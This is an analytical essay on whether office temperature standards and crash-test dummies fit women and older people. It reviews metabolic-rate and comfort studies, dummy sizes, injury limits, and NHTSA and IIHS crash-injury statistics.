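In 2015 Boris Kingma and Wouter van Marken Lichtenbelt of Maastricht University proposed a different explanation, which newspapers around the world reported. They argued that standard metabolic rates describe an average man and may overestimate women's rates by up to 35 per cent. If the overestimate is 35 per cent, the true rate is 26 per cent below the standard value. Maastricht University's *Energy-efficient buildings by taking into account female metabolism* instead gives women's rates as 20 to 35 per cent lower than men's.

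Their own measurements came from 16 women doing sedentary work, whose metabolic rates were below the standard value. They worked out what this meant for room temperature using a biophysical model like the one described in *Beyond the classic thermoneutral zone* (Kingma, Frijns and colleagues, 2014). PMV covers heat flow from the skin to the surroundings, and this model adds the flow from the body's core to the skin. The model calculates the room temperatures at which the body can balance the two flows by adjusting blood flow in the skin.

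A simplified calculation of heat flow from the body's core gives a somewhat larger shift than the 2 degrees from the ISO equations. With the core at 37 °C and the room at 21.6 °C, the difference is 15.4 degrees. If insulation is fixed, this difference is proportional to the heat flowing outwards, so a body that produces 20 per cent less heat needs a difference about 3 degrees smaller, which means a room at 24.7 °C. The calculation leaves out evaporation and changes in blood flow. Body fat adds insulation and lowers the room temperature a person needs, so the calculation can give different results for slim and heavy people of the same sex.

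The main objection is that women in the climate chambers preferred almost the same temperature as men, not one 2 or 3 degrees warmer. According to REHVA, 488 men preferred 25.4 °C on average and 488 women preferred 25.8 °C, in the same clothing and doing the same sedentary activity. In a separate experiment with 32 people of each sex, the averages were 25.0 and 25.1 °C. REHVA also points out that Kingma and van Marken Lichtenbelt measured 16 women but no men, and compared the women with a value for a standard man from the literature.

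REHVA accepts that women's metabolism is "somewhat lower" but says that their cooler skin and lower moisture loss compensate for it. A rough calculation from its figures suggests that they do compensate, but not for a difference as large as 20 per cent. In the smaller experiment, comfortable women lost 2.9 grams less moisture per square metre of skin per hour than the men, which reduces heat loss by about 2 watts per square metre. Their skin was also 0.2 °C cooler, which reduces heat loss by roughly another watt. Heat production equals heat loss in a steady state, so these women produced only about 5 per cent less heat per square metre than the men.

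Other measurements show a larger gap, partly because they use different units. *Resting metabolic rate is lower in women than in men* (1993) found averages of 1,740 kilocalories a day in 328 men and 1,348 in 194 women, a gap of 23 per cent. Comfort standards count heat per square metre of skin, and women on average have less skin. If men have 1.9 square metres and women 1.7, the gap falls to 13 per cent. Rupp, Piil and colleagues (2023), in *Sex differences in metabolic rate at different activity levels*, also found a lower resting rate in women after adjusting for body surface, but no significant difference during moderate cycling. Their measured rates were below the standard values overall, which suggests that the tables may be too high for men as well.

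There is a similar confusion about the "average man". *Metabolic equivalent* (2005) reports that exercise science's MET came from the resting oxygen use of one 40-year-old man who weighed 70 kg. That MET measures energy per kilogram of body weight and is a different unit from the met in comfort standards.

Designers are free to enter a lower metabolic rate for women, as defenders of the standards can also point out, but doing so may make the target too warm. The chamber studies treated sitting still as 1 to 1.1 met for everyone. If the women were producing less heat than that, the comfort votes already reflect it, and entering their measured rate would raise the target by about 2 °C, to a temperature that women in the chambers did not prefer. REHVA similarly calls metabolic rate a proxy for activity, but it goes too far in saying that the rate is not an input to a heat balance, since it is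 one in ISO's equations.

Field data also suggest that metabolic rate affects neutral temperature less than the PMV formula predicts. Yang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Effects of metabolic rate on the human thermal responses*, analysed a large Chinese database and found that each additional 0.1 met lowered the neutral temperature by about 0.3 °C. At that rate, the difference between 1.2 and 0.96 met would change it by 0.7 °C, about a third of what PMV predicts. However, the people in the database could change their clothes, and the comparison was between activities such as sitting and walking. Men had lower neutral temperatures than women, but the gap narrowed as activity increased.

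### Clothing and overcooling

ASHRAE's *Thermal Comfort Mythologies* denies that Standard 55 favours men and says that the main source of the difference between the sexes is what people choose, or have, to wear. In the European temperature ranges, a change from 1 to 0.5 clo raises the middle of the range by 2.5 °C. An outfit lighter by 0.2 clo would therefore raise someone's preferred temperature by about 1 °C, more than the difference between the sexes in the chambers.

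It is uncertain whether women's office clothes are that much lighter. Parkinson and colleagues say that evidence of meaningful differences in summer office clothing is lacking, and in their survey an inflexible clothing policy was the least common reason for dissatisfaction. That is some evidence against ASHRAE's view, although a woman in a light dress next to a man in a suit might well blame the air conditioning rather than the dress code.

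Overcooling seems to be a better explanation for the complaints in American summers. ASHRAE, REHVA, and Parkinson and colleagues all attribute it to faults in buildings or how people run them. Some systems cool the air heavily to remove humidity, others work badly when demand is low, and some operators choose a low setpoint. ASHRAE has an obvious interest in blaming the buildings rather than its standard. Parkinson and colleagues have less reason to protect the standard, and they add that PMV itself contributes to overcooling because it tends to overestimate discomfort in warm rooms.

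A cold room can affect women more even if both sexes have almost the same ideal temperature. REHVA cites a meta-analysis by Karjalainen in which women were more likely than men to report dissatisfaction, by a ratio of 1.74, close to the figure in the American survey. Most of the studies Karjalainen reviewed found no significant difference in neutral temperature, but women were more sensitive to deviations from it, particularly when the room was too cool. If this explanation is right, raising summer temperatures to the range the standards already recommend would remove much of the gap without changing the metabolic rate they assume.

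The account is less convincing for winter. At the average winter temperature of 23.4 °C, PMV predicts that people in winter clothes will be slightly warm, yet the dissatisfied people in the survey were more often too cold. Some buildings may be cold and some desks draughty despite the average, or many Californians may wear less than 1 clo in January. Lower metabolic rates could also contribute. The pattern also appears outside the United States. *Designing for Gender Equality* (Amajuoyi, 2020) surveyed 193 people in nine offices in London, San Francisco, Rio de Janeiro and Doha, and found that most women felt their office was cool or cold while most men felt it was neutral or warm. That survey was small and voluntary, and its results can't be used to distinguish between the explanations.

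### Older people and people with disabilities

There is much less evidence about age. Parkinson and colleagues found no meaningful differences in satisfaction between age groups, but office surveys reach few people past retirement age. Wang, Lin and colleagues' review of chamber and field studies, *Individual difference in thermal comfort*, found no consistent conclusion about the size of differences between young and old, or between women and men.

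In *OccuReward* (2026), the temperatures at which people said they were comfortable were unexpectedly lower for older women than for young men. The paper used records from the same global database as Cheung and colleagues. The middle half of the air temperatures ran from 21.3 to 23.8 °C for women aged 65 to 95 and from 23.6 to 27.7 °C for men aged 18 to 35. This is weak evidence that older women prefer cooler rooms, because there were only 298 records for them and the figures depend on where researchers surveyed people. A young man in a warm country can be comfortable at 27 °C without preferring it to 23 °C. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Revisiting individual and group differences in thermal comfort based on ASHRAE database*, found that geography and the type of heating and cooling had the most influence on neutral temperature in that database.

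A model based on body heat predicts the opposite. *Modelling drivers of variance and adaptation for the prediction of thermal perception* (Schweiker, 2019) calculates heating setpoints for a Swiss apartment building of 19 °C for a young man and 23 °C for an elderly woman, both of normal weight. The model represents ageing only through a lower basal metabolic rate, and Schweiker warns that other changes in an ageing body could alter the result. Neither work gives a reliable setpoint for older staff.

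Disability is largely missing from these studies. Parkinson and colleagues did not report results for disabled people, and some studies exclude people whose health affects their response to temperature. *Replication of Thermal Comfort Cohort Models* (Hirsch, Ceplak and colleagues, 2026), for example, excluded volunteers with chronic conditions or medication that might interfere with temperature regulation. Such people may be among those furthest from the target, and some may be too hot rather than too cold. Multiple sclerosis often makes people more sensitive to heat, so a warmer office could be worse for them.

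### Temperature and mental performance

If temperature affects how well people think, the harm goes beyond discomfort. *Battle for the thermostat* (Chang and Kajackaite, 2019) tested 543 students in Berlin in 24 sessions at temperatures from 16 to 33 °C. The students added two-digit numbers, built German words from ten letters, and answered three questions that each had a tempting but wrong answer. They were paid for correct answers.

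For each additional degree, women solved 1.76 per cent more sums and men solved 0.63 per cent fewer. On the word task, women improved by 1.03 per cent per degree and men got worse by 0.6 per cent. Neither decline among men was statistically significant. The difference between the sexes was significant for the sums but not for the words (p = 0.079). Temperature had no effect on the third task.

Chang and Kajackaite conclude that offices with equal numbers of men and women should be significantly warmer, but their experiment gives limited support for this. Across all the students, temperature had no detectable effect on performance in any of the tasks. The experiment covered a far wider range of temperatures than most offices do, and only 71 students, or about three sessions, worked at 25 to 30 °C, the range most relevant to turning up the thermostat. The students were also in the room for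 only about an hour, so they couldn't get used to the temperature over weeks.

No direct replication seems to have followed, but two later studies are relevant. *Sex differences in autonomic functions and cognitive performance during cold-air exposure*, a 2024 experiment, found that women reacted more slowly in cold air on two tasks, while men reacted faster on one of them. *New considerations for representing moisture in indoor thermal conditions*, from 2025, found no consistent link between feeling neither warm nor cool and doing better on cognitive tests. People who felt warm did somewhat better, though the difference was not always statistically significant. It seems plausible that cold rooms impair some women's work, but the size of the effect in an ordinary office is unknown.

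### Differences within each sex

The average difference between men and women is small compared with the variation within each sex. Suppose preferred temperatures have a standard deviation of 1 °C within each sex, as in the earlier thermostat example, and women's average is 0.4 °C higher, as in the larger set of chamber tests. A randomly chosen woman would then want a warmer room than a randomly chosen man about 61 per cent of the time. If the gap were 2 °C, the figure would be 92 per cent. In the American survey, sex explains only about 2 per cent of the variance in who is dissatisfied, calculated from the estimated percentages.

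In Schweiker's model, the comfortable ranges of men and women also overlap widely, and body build shifts the range within each sex. *Association of thermal perceptions, metabolic rate, clothing, and local skin temperature*, a 2025 field study of air-conditioned offices, found that people with a "cold constitution" (a tendency to chill easily) felt cooler than their colleagues in summer but not in winter. They were also shorter and lighter on average, and the comparison group had more men than women, so the study can't cleanly separate the effect of constitution from the effects of size and sex.

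Hirsch and colleagues tested whether knowing what kind of person someone is helps to predict their temperature preference. An earlier study had reported that it did. For four weeks, 72 office workers wore smartwatches that prompted them seven times a day to report whether they would prefer to be cooler, warmer or neither. Models that grouped people by questionnaire answers, including demographics and personality, did no better than always predicting the most common preference. On a score that gives rarer preferences equal weight, the models did worse than random guesses made in proportion to how often each preference occurred. Grouping people by similar temperature preferences did not help either.

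The study had few examples of the rarer answers, so it could have missed a modest benefit. Its result is consistent with the finding that women are more often cold, since a group can complain more on average even if knowing that someone belongs to it doesn't help much in predicting how they will feel on a given afternoon. But the result is a reason not to replace one office target with separate targets for men and women. If an office raised the temperature to suit the average woman, some women would be too warm and some men would still be cold.

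## How a crash-test dummy turns a reference body into a pass mark

A crash-test dummy is built to the measurements of a body, and testers attach limits to it that reflect an estimate of how much force that body can take. As with office temperature, engineers fit the product to a reference person, though in this case without a vote.

Researchers measure a population, regulators pick a percentile of height and weight, and manufacturers build a dummy of that size with sensors in its head, neck, chest and legs. After a crash test, laboratories compare the sensor readings with injury criteria, which are limits on forces, accelerations and deflections. Most of these limits come from experiments on dead bodies. A car passes if the readings stay within the limits, and consumer programmes also convert the readings into star ratings.

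### A man and his scaled-down copy

In the Hybrid III family of crash-test dummies, the 50th-percentile male is about 5 ft 9 in (175 cm) tall and weighs about 172 lb (78 kg). The 5th-percentile female is about 4 ft 11 in (151 cm) tall and weighs about 108 lb (49 kg). The 95th-percentile male weighs about 223 lb (101 kg).

The female dummy is largely a scaled-down version of the male one. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) sets US car-safety rules. According to its *Progress with THOR-05F, WorldSID-05F, and Female Crash Safety Research* (2026), early developers started with a mid-size man and scaled the design to a small woman and a large man. To scale down a chest, engineers reduce its dimensions and mass and adjust the stiffness of its ribs.

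Testers have scaled the limits in the same way. Euro NCAP, the main European star-rating programme, gives a car full marks for the chest if the breastbone moves less than a set distance towards the spine. Ellway, Sandner and colleagues explain in *Implementation of Equitable Occupant Protection in the Euro NCAP Consumer Rating Scheme* that the programme set the small woman's limit at 18 mm by scaling down the mid-size man's 22 mm, a ratio of 0.82. The US legal limits, which a page on the UBC Wiki gives as 63 mm for the man and 52 mm for the woman, have nearly the same ratio. This scaling assumes that a woman's chest differs from a man's only in size. If her ribs are also weaker for their size, the scaled limit is too lenient.

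Even the scaled body was hard to reproduce. The small dummy has a steel spine, six bands for ribs, and a foam-filled vinyl jacket representing flesh, including breasts. NHTSA added it to US regulations in 2000, but acknowledged in *Anthropomorphic Test Devices, HIII 5th Percentile Female Test Dummy; Incorporation by Reference* (2025) that none of the jackets on the market had ever met the official specification. The two sheets of the official drawing showed the breasts in different positions. Two manufacturers made different jackets, and Canadian researchers found that they gave different chest readings in the same kinds of test. From about 2006, NHTSA dealt with this by testing each car with whichever brand the carmaker had used. A corrected specification took effect in February 2025.

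### Why regulators chose these sizes

A mid-size man is an obvious choice for a single dummy, since more men are near the middle of the size range than near either end. NHTSA chose a very small woman for another dummy because airbags in the 1990s killed a number of short drivers, many of them women, who sat close to the steering wheel. NHTSA's *Anthropomorphic Test Dummy; Occupant Crash Protection*, the rule that adopted the small dummy, lists its purposes as ensuring that airbags protect small adults and teenagers and reducing the injuries that airbags cause them. A dummy representing an average woman would have been a milder test for airbag injuries, because an average woman sits further back.

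A doorway tall enough for one person also fits anyone shorter, but crash protection carries over less reliably to other sizes. A car that protects dummies representing a 49 kg woman and a 78 kg man will probably protect a woman between them in size, but this isn't guaranteed. She sits in a different place from either dummy, and the belt crosses her body at a different angle.

If women's heights average 162 cm with a standard deviation of 6.5 cm, about nine in ten women are taller than the small dummy and shorter than the male one. None of the US, UN or Euro NCAP tests uses a dummy the size of an average woman. In US side-impact tests, NHTSA uses a dummy of 5th-percentile size to represent everyone up to 5 ft 4 in (163 cm). People in that height range suffered 34 per cent of the serious and fatal injuries in the agency's crash data.

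The tests leave out other people too. No dummy represents an old person, because age weakens bones without necessarily changing a person's size, so testers can only allow for age by tightening the limits. The US and UN crash tests don't use the large male dummy, and Euro NCAP uses it only on sleds and in simulations. No dummy represents a short, heavy person. Under Euro NCAP's *Assessment Modifiers* (2026), testers can deduct points if they expect a car to protect people of other sizes, or in other seating positions, less well than the dummy's readings suggest. This helps, but testers have to recognise the problem from a test on a different body.

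### From a sensor reading to a risk of injury

For the head, testers use the head injury criterion (HIC). They take the acceleration *a*(*t*) in multiples of gravity and search for the time window, up to 15 milliseconds long, that gives the largest value of

HIC = (*t*₂ − *t*₁) × [average of *a* between *t*₁ and *t*₂]^2.5

The exponent makes a short, violent blow score higher than a long, gentle one with the same total change of speed. A steady 74 g for 15 milliseconds gives 700, which is the limit for every adult dummy in Euro NCAP's *Crash Protection Frontal Impact Protocol* (2026). Other limits vary with the dummy's size. The maximum force allowed in the thigh is 6.2 kilonewtons for the small woman, 9.1 for the mid-size man and 11.5 for the large man.

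In the Hybrid III's chest, a single gauge behind the middle of the breastbone measures how far the chest compresses. To interpret such a measurement, researchers need to know how often real chests break at a given compression. Kent and Patrie (2004), in *Chest deflection tolerance to blunt anterior loading is sensitive to age*, collected 93 tests on human bodies in which a belt, an airbag, both, or a blunt disc had pressed on the chest. They fitted a logistic curve for the probability of more than six broken ribs:

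*P* = 1 / (1 + e^−*q*), where *q* = −9.32 + 0.0474 × age + 0.1838 × *C*

Here *C* is the compression as a percentage of the chest's depth. A second curve of the same form gives the probability of at least one broken rib. Suppose a crash compresses three people's chests by 30 per cent.

| Age | At least one broken rib | More than six broken ribs |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 34% | 8% |
| 50 | 68% | 19% |
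| 70 | 90% | 38% |

The same compression is therefore more than four times as likely to cause severe injury at 70 as at 30. There is good evidence that the risk rises with age, but the size of the increase is uncertain. Forty extra years multiply the odds of more than six fractures by 6.7, with a 95 per cent interval of about 1.2 to 36, calculated from the standard error that Kent and Patrie report. Their median subject was 60, so the figures for a 30-year-old are based on few young bodies.

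Sex made no significant difference in this dataset, in which 66 of the 93 subjects were male. *Reassessing PMHS Rib Fractures in Front Sled Tests to Improve Modern Restraint Systems* (Brumbelow, 2024) did find a difference in 113 sled tests with modern types of belt. At the same crash severity, the odds of six or more broken ribs were 6.6 times as high for female subjects as for male subjects, with an interval from 1.9 to 23. Leaving out bodies lighter than 55 kg reduced the ratio to 4.3. Age did not predict six or more fractures, though it tended to predict nine or more.

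Both findings can be right, because Kent and Patrie compared men and women whose chests had compressed by the same fraction, while Brumbelow compared them in crashes of the same severity. Women's chests may compress more in the same crash. If they do, adjusting the limit for women would not be enough, since the dummy's chest would also have to compress as a woman's does.

### How risk becomes a pass mark

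The curves give a probability of injury, but someone has to decide how much risk is acceptable and for whom. UN Regulation 137, which covers full-width frontal crashes, limits chest compression to 34 mm for the small female dummy. According to Ellway and colleagues, that much compression corresponds to a 50 per cent risk of serious chest injury for a 65-year-old. GlobalAutoRegs, a website that tracks vehicle regulations, describes the limit as aimed particularly at injuries to elderly people. The limit was originally 42 mm and was due to drop to 34 mm in 2020.

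Carmakers had opposed the lower figure. In a record of the negotiations on GlobalAutoRegs, their international association objects that 34 mm would address only a limited percentage of the population and would leave too little room for variation between dummies. The second objection is fair, given the trouble with the jackets. The first is an argument for designing for the majority. It is weaker for a limit than for an office temperature, because a younger passenger isn't obviously worse off if the belt presses less hard on her chest.

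Euro NCAP also varies the assumed age. The small dummy's limit is 34 mm in tests at 35 and 50 km/h, based on a 65-year-old, and 42 mm at 56 km/h, based on a 45-year-old. Ellway and colleagues justify the stricter limit at lower speeds by pointing out that many elderly people are injured in fairly mild crashes.

Euro NCAP divides the range between full marks and none into three equal bands, worth 80, 40 and 20 per cent of the available points. In its 50 km/h offset crash, the front passenger's chest and abdomen are together worth 1.25 points. If the chest gives the worst reading in that region, a compression of 17 mm earns all 1.25 points, 20 mm earns 1, 25 mm earns 0.5 and 30 mm earns 0.25. At 34 mm the car gets no points for the region and can't get five stars.

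In 2026 the programme changed how it combines scores from different seats. Previously, the adult score used the worse of the driver and passenger readings for each body region, so a carmaker could improve it only by helping the worse-protected dummy. Testers now score each seat separately and add up the points, so a good result for the man can make up for a mediocre one for the small woman, and the reverse. Ellway and colleagues say they needed the change to test different sizes of dummy in the same seat. The fifth-star rule keeps some of the old protection.

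The US ratings instead convert each dummy's readings into probabilities of serious injury to the head, neck, chest and thigh, then combine them into the chance of at least one such injury.

### Who sits where in late 2026

The table lists the adult dummies in the main frontal crash tests. "Man" means a 50th-percentile male and "small woman" a 5th-percentile female.

| Test | Crash | Driver | Front passenger | Rear |
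|---|---|---|---|---|
| US rule (FMVSS 208) | Full width, belted, up to 56 km/h | Man; repeated with small woman | Same as driver | None |
| US rule (FMVSS 208) | Full width, unbelted, 32–40 km/h | Man; repeated with small woman | Same as driver | None |
| US star rating | Full width, 56 km/h | Man | Small woman | None |
| UN Regulation 94 | Offset, 56 km/h | Man | Man | None |
| UN Regulation 137 | Full width, 50 km/h | Man | Small woman | None |
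| Euro NCAP | Offset, 50 km/h | Man | Small woman | Two child dummies |
| Euro NCAP | Full width, 35 km/h | Small woman | Man | Small woman |

Almost all of these are Hybrid III dummies. The male dummy in Euro NCAP's two crashes is a newer design, THOR, which measures the chest at four points. In 2023, NHTSA proposed adding the male THOR to its regulations, but it had still not decided in 2026. The UN rules are also under review, but GlobalAutoRegs' *Equitable occupant protection task force 4* (2026) shows that experts were still setting priorities in July.

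In the driver's seat, the UN rules require only a mid-size male dummy, and the US star rating uses a male dummy in its only frontal crash. But the US rule includes a small female dummy in both front seats, and Regulation 137 includes one as a passenger. Ellway and colleagues therefore overstate the case when they write that engineers design restraints mainly for the mid-size man because legislation requires nothing else.

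Side tests use other dummies. *Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards* describes a US rule that uses a mid-size male dummy and a small female dummy in two tests, one in which a moving barrier hits the car and one in which the car slides into a pole. In the US star ratings, the barrier test puts the male dummy in the driver's seat and the female dummy behind it, and the pole test puts the female dummy in the driver's seat. The UN pole test, Regulation 135, whose text appears in the Australian Government's *Australian Design Rule 4/05 Seatbelts* (2015), uses only a mid-size male dummy called WorldSID. The UN barrier test also uses a mid-size male dummy. WorldSID is also the only adult dummy in Euro NCAP's *Crash Protection Side Impact Protocol* (2026), so a European car can earn five stars without anyone testing how its side airbags protect a small woman.

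### How a car comes to fit its test

Engineers can adjust when an airbag fires and how quickly it deflates, how hard the belt tightens at the start of a crash, and the force at which it begins to give way. They test combinations in simulations and on sleds until the dummy's readings are within the limits. A simple calculation shows why one setting can't suit everybody.

Suppose the belt and airbag stop the 78 kg dummy with a steady force over 30 cm of travel inside the cabin, and ignore the crumpling of the car. Force times distance must equal the occupant's kinetic energy, ½*mv*², so at a given speed the stopping distance is proportional to mass. The same force stops the 49 kg dummy in 19 cm, at 1.6 times the deceleration, and the 101 kg dummy in 39 cm. If the steering wheel is 35 cm away, the large man hits it, while the small woman stops more abruptly than she needs to.

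Speed matters in the same way, because the energy at 35 km/h is only 39 per cent of that at 56 km/h. A belt tuned to stop the 78 kg dummy in 30 cm in the faster crash stops it in about 12 cm in the slower one, though 39 per cent of the force would have stopped it in the full 30 cm. A young man may not notice the extra force, but it could break an old man's ribs. Euro NCAP has added a 35 km/h crash for this reason, and Seidl suggested that UN tests could also encourage restraints that adapt to milder impacts.

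A carmaker can also improve a reading without improving protection. Since 2011, the US star rating has let manufacturers choose the height of the belt's upper anchorage for the test. Most tests since then have used the highest position, which moves the belt towards the small dummy's neck and away from the gauge in the middle of its chest. *Application of Multiple Rib Gages to Improve Chest Injury Measurements*, by Digges, Dalmotas and Prasad, describes two crashes of a Dodge Caliber that differed only in the belt's position. With the anchorage at the top, the gauge read 11.8 mm, which corresponds to a 0.6 per cent risk of serious chest injury. With the belt across the gauge, the reading was 34.5 mm, which corresponds to a 15 per cent risk on the standard curve and 44.7 per cent on a curve for older women.

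Digges and colleagues then put extra sensors in the small dummy and repeated the comparison on a sled, with the seat fully forward.

| Belt anchorage | Central gauge | Highest reading anywhere on the chest |
|---|---|---|
| Top | 20.4 mm | 30.2 mm |
| Bottom | 29.8 mm | 30.4 mm |

Raising the anchorage hardly changed the greatest compression, but at the top setting the official gauge missed a third of it. The higher setting did reduce compression on the other side of the chest, so it may have had some benefit.

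Eggers, Schießler and colleagues, in *Sensitivity of Chest Deflection Measurements in THOR-5F and Hybrid III Small Female*, found a smaller drop in the central reading, from 22 to 18 mm, when they moved the belt towards the neck. A manufacturer could legitimately prefer this position because the belt was less likely to slip off the shoulder. But people don't seem to position the belt this way. In German accident records, 59 per cent of drivers and 65 per cent of front passengers 145 to 155 cm tall had the anchorage at its lowest setting. Eggers and colleagues recommended testing at that setting, which Euro NCAP's 2026 protocol now requires for the small dummy.

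Side airbags have a similar problem. If WorldSID's arm lines up with its top rib, the arm can push the rib in by 40 mm instead of 20, which raises the estimated risk of chest injury from zero to 50 per cent. Ellway and colleagues report that manufacturers responded with measures to lift the dummy's arm clear of the rib, and that this has influenced side airbag design. The dummy's ribs are wider than a person's at that height, so the measures may do little for real passengers. Euro NCAP now lets a carmaker ask for a different assessment of that rib if simulations with a human body model show no added risk.

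The chest reading is an imperfect predictor of injury even when the belt is in the right place. Brumbelow cites a comparison with real crashes in which the Hybrid III's chest compression predicted moderate injuries with some success, but not serious ones. For THOR, higher compression went with fewer injuries. The best predictor was peak tension in the shoulder belt. In Brumbelow's own analysis, the odds of six or more broken ribs were about a tenth as high for subjects with an airbag as for those without one. But neither dummy's chest reading properly distinguishes belt pressure from airbag pressure, so a carmaker that shifts some of the load from the belt to the airbag could protect people better without improving its test result much.

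## Who is injured more in crashes, and how much the test body explains

A crash test shows how a dummy fares, so researchers have to use records of real crashes to find out who is injured more. The broadest US comparison of the sexes comes from NHTSA. *Sex-Based Differences in Odds of Motor Vehicle Crash Injury Outcomes* (Craig, Atwood and colleagues, 2026) found that women had higher odds than men of many moderate injuries, especially to the arms, legs and feet, but found no significant difference in deaths.

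### NHTSA's 150 injury models

The study combines two samples of police-reported crashes in which at least one vehicle had to be towed, one from 2000 to 2015 and the other from 2017 to 2022. Technicians investigate about 4,000 such crashes a year. The samples include about 177,000 people, and the analysis covers those aged 13 or over.

Craig and colleagues looked at 25 injury outcomes, four for overall severity and 21 for specific parts of the body. They used the Abbreviated Injury Scale, on which 1 is minor, 2 moderate, 3 serious and 6 maximal. They fitted a separate model for each outcome in each of six groups of crashes, 150 in all. Each model estimates how the odds of injury differ between women and men when up to 22 other factors are the same, including age, height, belt use, seat, vehicle type and change in speed during the crash.

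Women's odds were significantly higher in 39 of the models, or 26 per cent. In frontal crashes, their odds of a moderate or worse injury were 46 per cent higher than men's. Their odds were 62 per cent higher for lower-limb injuries and 128 per cent higher for foot and ankle injuries, though the interval for the latter runs from 23 to 321 per cent. NHTSA described these as differences in risk when it announced the study. Describing odds as risk is less misleading here than it was for the office survey, because only about 6 per cent of men in frontal crashes had a moderate or worse injury. At that rate, 46 per cent higher odds means about 42 per cent higher risk.

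The other 111 models, or 74 per cent, showed no significant difference. Women's estimated odds were higher in 81 of them and men's in 30.

| Crash group | Share of people | Women significantly higher | Women higher, not significant | Men higher, not significant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frontal | 60% | 8 | 15 | 2 |
| Side, sitting on the struck side | 14% | 1 | 15 | 9 |
| Side, sitting away from it | 14% | 4 | 16 | 5 |
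| Rear | 8% | 0 | 16 | 9 |
| Rollover | 4% | 14 | 10 | 1 |
| All except rollovers | 96% | 12 | 9 | 4 |

If there were no real differences, 150 tests would still produce seven or eight significant results by chance, split between the sexes. The actual count, 39 for women and none for men, is well beyond that, though the models overlap. For example, a broken ankle in a frontal crash counts towards the foot and ankle, the lower limb and overall severity, and all three count again in the last row of the table. The 26 per cent is therefore a share of models, not the share of injuries or crashes in which women fare worse.

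Many of the non-significant results come from small numbers of cases. In rear crashes, the estimated odds of a serious injury are 9 per cent lower for women, but the confidence interval runs from 59 per cent lower to 103 per cent higher, so the data are consistent with a large difference in either direction.

The gap shrinks as injuries get worse. Across all crashes except rollovers, women's odds were 39 per cent higher than men's for moderate or worse injuries and 15 per cent higher for serious or worse ones. They were 2 per cent lower for severe or worse injuries and 11 per cent lower for death. Only the 39 per cent difference is significant. *Examination of Crash Injury Risk as a Function of Occupant* found a similar pattern, with odds 33.9 per cent higher for moderate or worse injuries and 4.5 per cent higher for serious or worse ones.

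Women's odds of a serious chest injury in a frontal crash were 19 per cent higher than men's, with an interval from 15 per cent lower to 66 per cent higher. This is far smaller than the 6.6-fold difference in Brumbelow's sled tests. The sled figure was for six or more broken ribs, and a chest injury can be serious with fewer, so the outcomes differ. Even so, the sled result clearly doesn't carry over directly to the road.

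### Why the published gap may be too small

About 68 per cent of the people in the samples lacked data on at least one variable used in the models. The change in speed was missing for 47 per cent, height for 35 per cent and the injury outcome for 21 per cent. Craig and colleagues filled each gap with a value from another person in the data, and repeated the process ten times to allow for the uncertainty. They matched people by the age of the vehicle and apparently not by sex. Fewer than 1 per cent of women with a recorded height were over 180 cm, but the share rose to nearly 6 per cent after the gaps were filled. Differences in how the sample was weighted are unlikely to explain the whole increase.

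If they filled in missing injuries in the same way, they assigned some women men's outcomes and some men women's, which would make the sexes look more alike. The results are consistent with this. Among people with complete records, women's odds of a moderate or worse injury were 85 per cent higher than men's, rather than the published 39 per cent, and their odds of a foot or ankle injury were 4.2 times men's, rather than 2.2 times. The published figures could well be too low, though the higher ones aren't necessarily right either, because people with complete records may be unusual in other ways.

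An earlier version of the study, from 2023, mistakenly left people with no injury to a given part of the body out of its model for that part. Its results were fairly evenly split between the sexes, and correcting the error moved them towards higher odds of injury for women.

### Earlier injury estimates

Bose, Segui-Gomez and Crandall (2011) estimated that belted women drivers had 47 per cent higher odds of severe injury than belted men in comparable crashes, after allowing for body size and crash severity. NHTSA's 46 per cent figure includes moderate injuries, so the two are not directly comparable. For serious or worse injuries in frontal crashes, NHTSA's estimate is 16 per cent and not statistically significant.

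Forman and colleagues (2019) studied belted people in the front seats in frontal crashes, allowing for crash severity, age, height, body mass index and the car's model year. Craig and colleagues report that women's odds in that study were 2.4 times men's for moderate or worse injuries, 1.7 times for serious or worse injuries and 3.8 times for ankle injuries. They attribute their own lower figures partly to newer cars and partly to including unbelted people and back seats. Belt use probably explains little of the difference, since limiting their model for all non-rollover crashes to belted people raised the figure for moderate or worse injuries only from 39 to 47 per cent.

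### Deaths in the same car

A more direct way to account for crash severity is to compare two people in the same car, since both were in the same crash. Suppose that 100 drivers die for every 100 front passengers when both are men, and 110 drivers die for every 100 front passengers when the driver is a woman and the passenger is a man. A woman driver's risk is then 10 per cent higher than a man's.

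In *Female Crash Fatality Risk Relative to Males for Similar Physical Impacts*, Noh, Atwood and colleagues (2022) applied this method, with an adjustment for age, to 255,566 vehicles in which the driver, the front passenger or both died in US crashes from 1975 to 2019.

| Vehicles | Women's excess risk of death | 95% margin |
|---|---|---|
| All model years, 1960–2020 | 17.9% | ± 1.1 |
| Model years 2010–2020 | 6.3% | ± 5.4 |
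| Model years 2015–2020 | 2.9% | ± 9.8 |
| Belts, no airbags | 21.0% | ± 3.5 |
| Belts and airbags | 9.7% | ± 2.1 |
| Airbags, and belts that tighten and then give way | 5.8% | ± 3.8 |

The last three rows cover belted people only. Newer cars have clearly narrowed the gap, but the estimate for the newest ones is too uncertain to show that it has closed, as the interval runs from 7 per cent lower risk for women to 13 per cent higher. Many people drive older cars, and in crashes from 2015 to 2019 women's excess risk was still 9.1 per cent. In cars struck on the side where the person was sitting, women's excess risk stayed at 20 per cent or more with every type of belt and airbag.

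*Female vs. male relative fatality risk in fatal motor vehicle crashes* (Abrams and Bass, 2024) used the same kind of comparison and found that, in car crashes from 2010 to 2020, 25-year-old women had an 11.7 per cent higher risk of death than men of the same age. This is less reassuring than the previous result but compatible with it, because Abrams and Bass grouped crashes by the year they happened, so their data include many older cars, and the 11.7 per cent figure is for an age at which the gap is wide. Noh and colleagues also found the largest excess among women aged 16 to 24, and men had the higher risk in some older groups.

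These findings are harder to reconcile with the 11 per cent lower odds of death for women in Craig and colleagues' models. When they included only vehicles with a driver and a front passenger, at least one of whom had died, women's odds were 12 per cent higher. Neither difference was statistically significant. The same-car method is probably the better guide for deaths, because it doesn't require the vehicle's change in speed, which investigators failed to record in nearly half the cases.

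### Smaller cars and different crashes

Researchers at the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a US body that crash-tests and rates cars, argue that much of the injury gap comes from the vehicles women drive and the crashes they have. According to its *Vehicle choice, crash differences help explain greater injury risks for women* (2021), more than 20 per cent of the men in its crash data were in pickups, compared with less than 5 per cent of the women. Men also tended to have the heavier vehicle within each class. When one car hits the side or back of another, men are more often driving the striking car, which is the safer one to be in.

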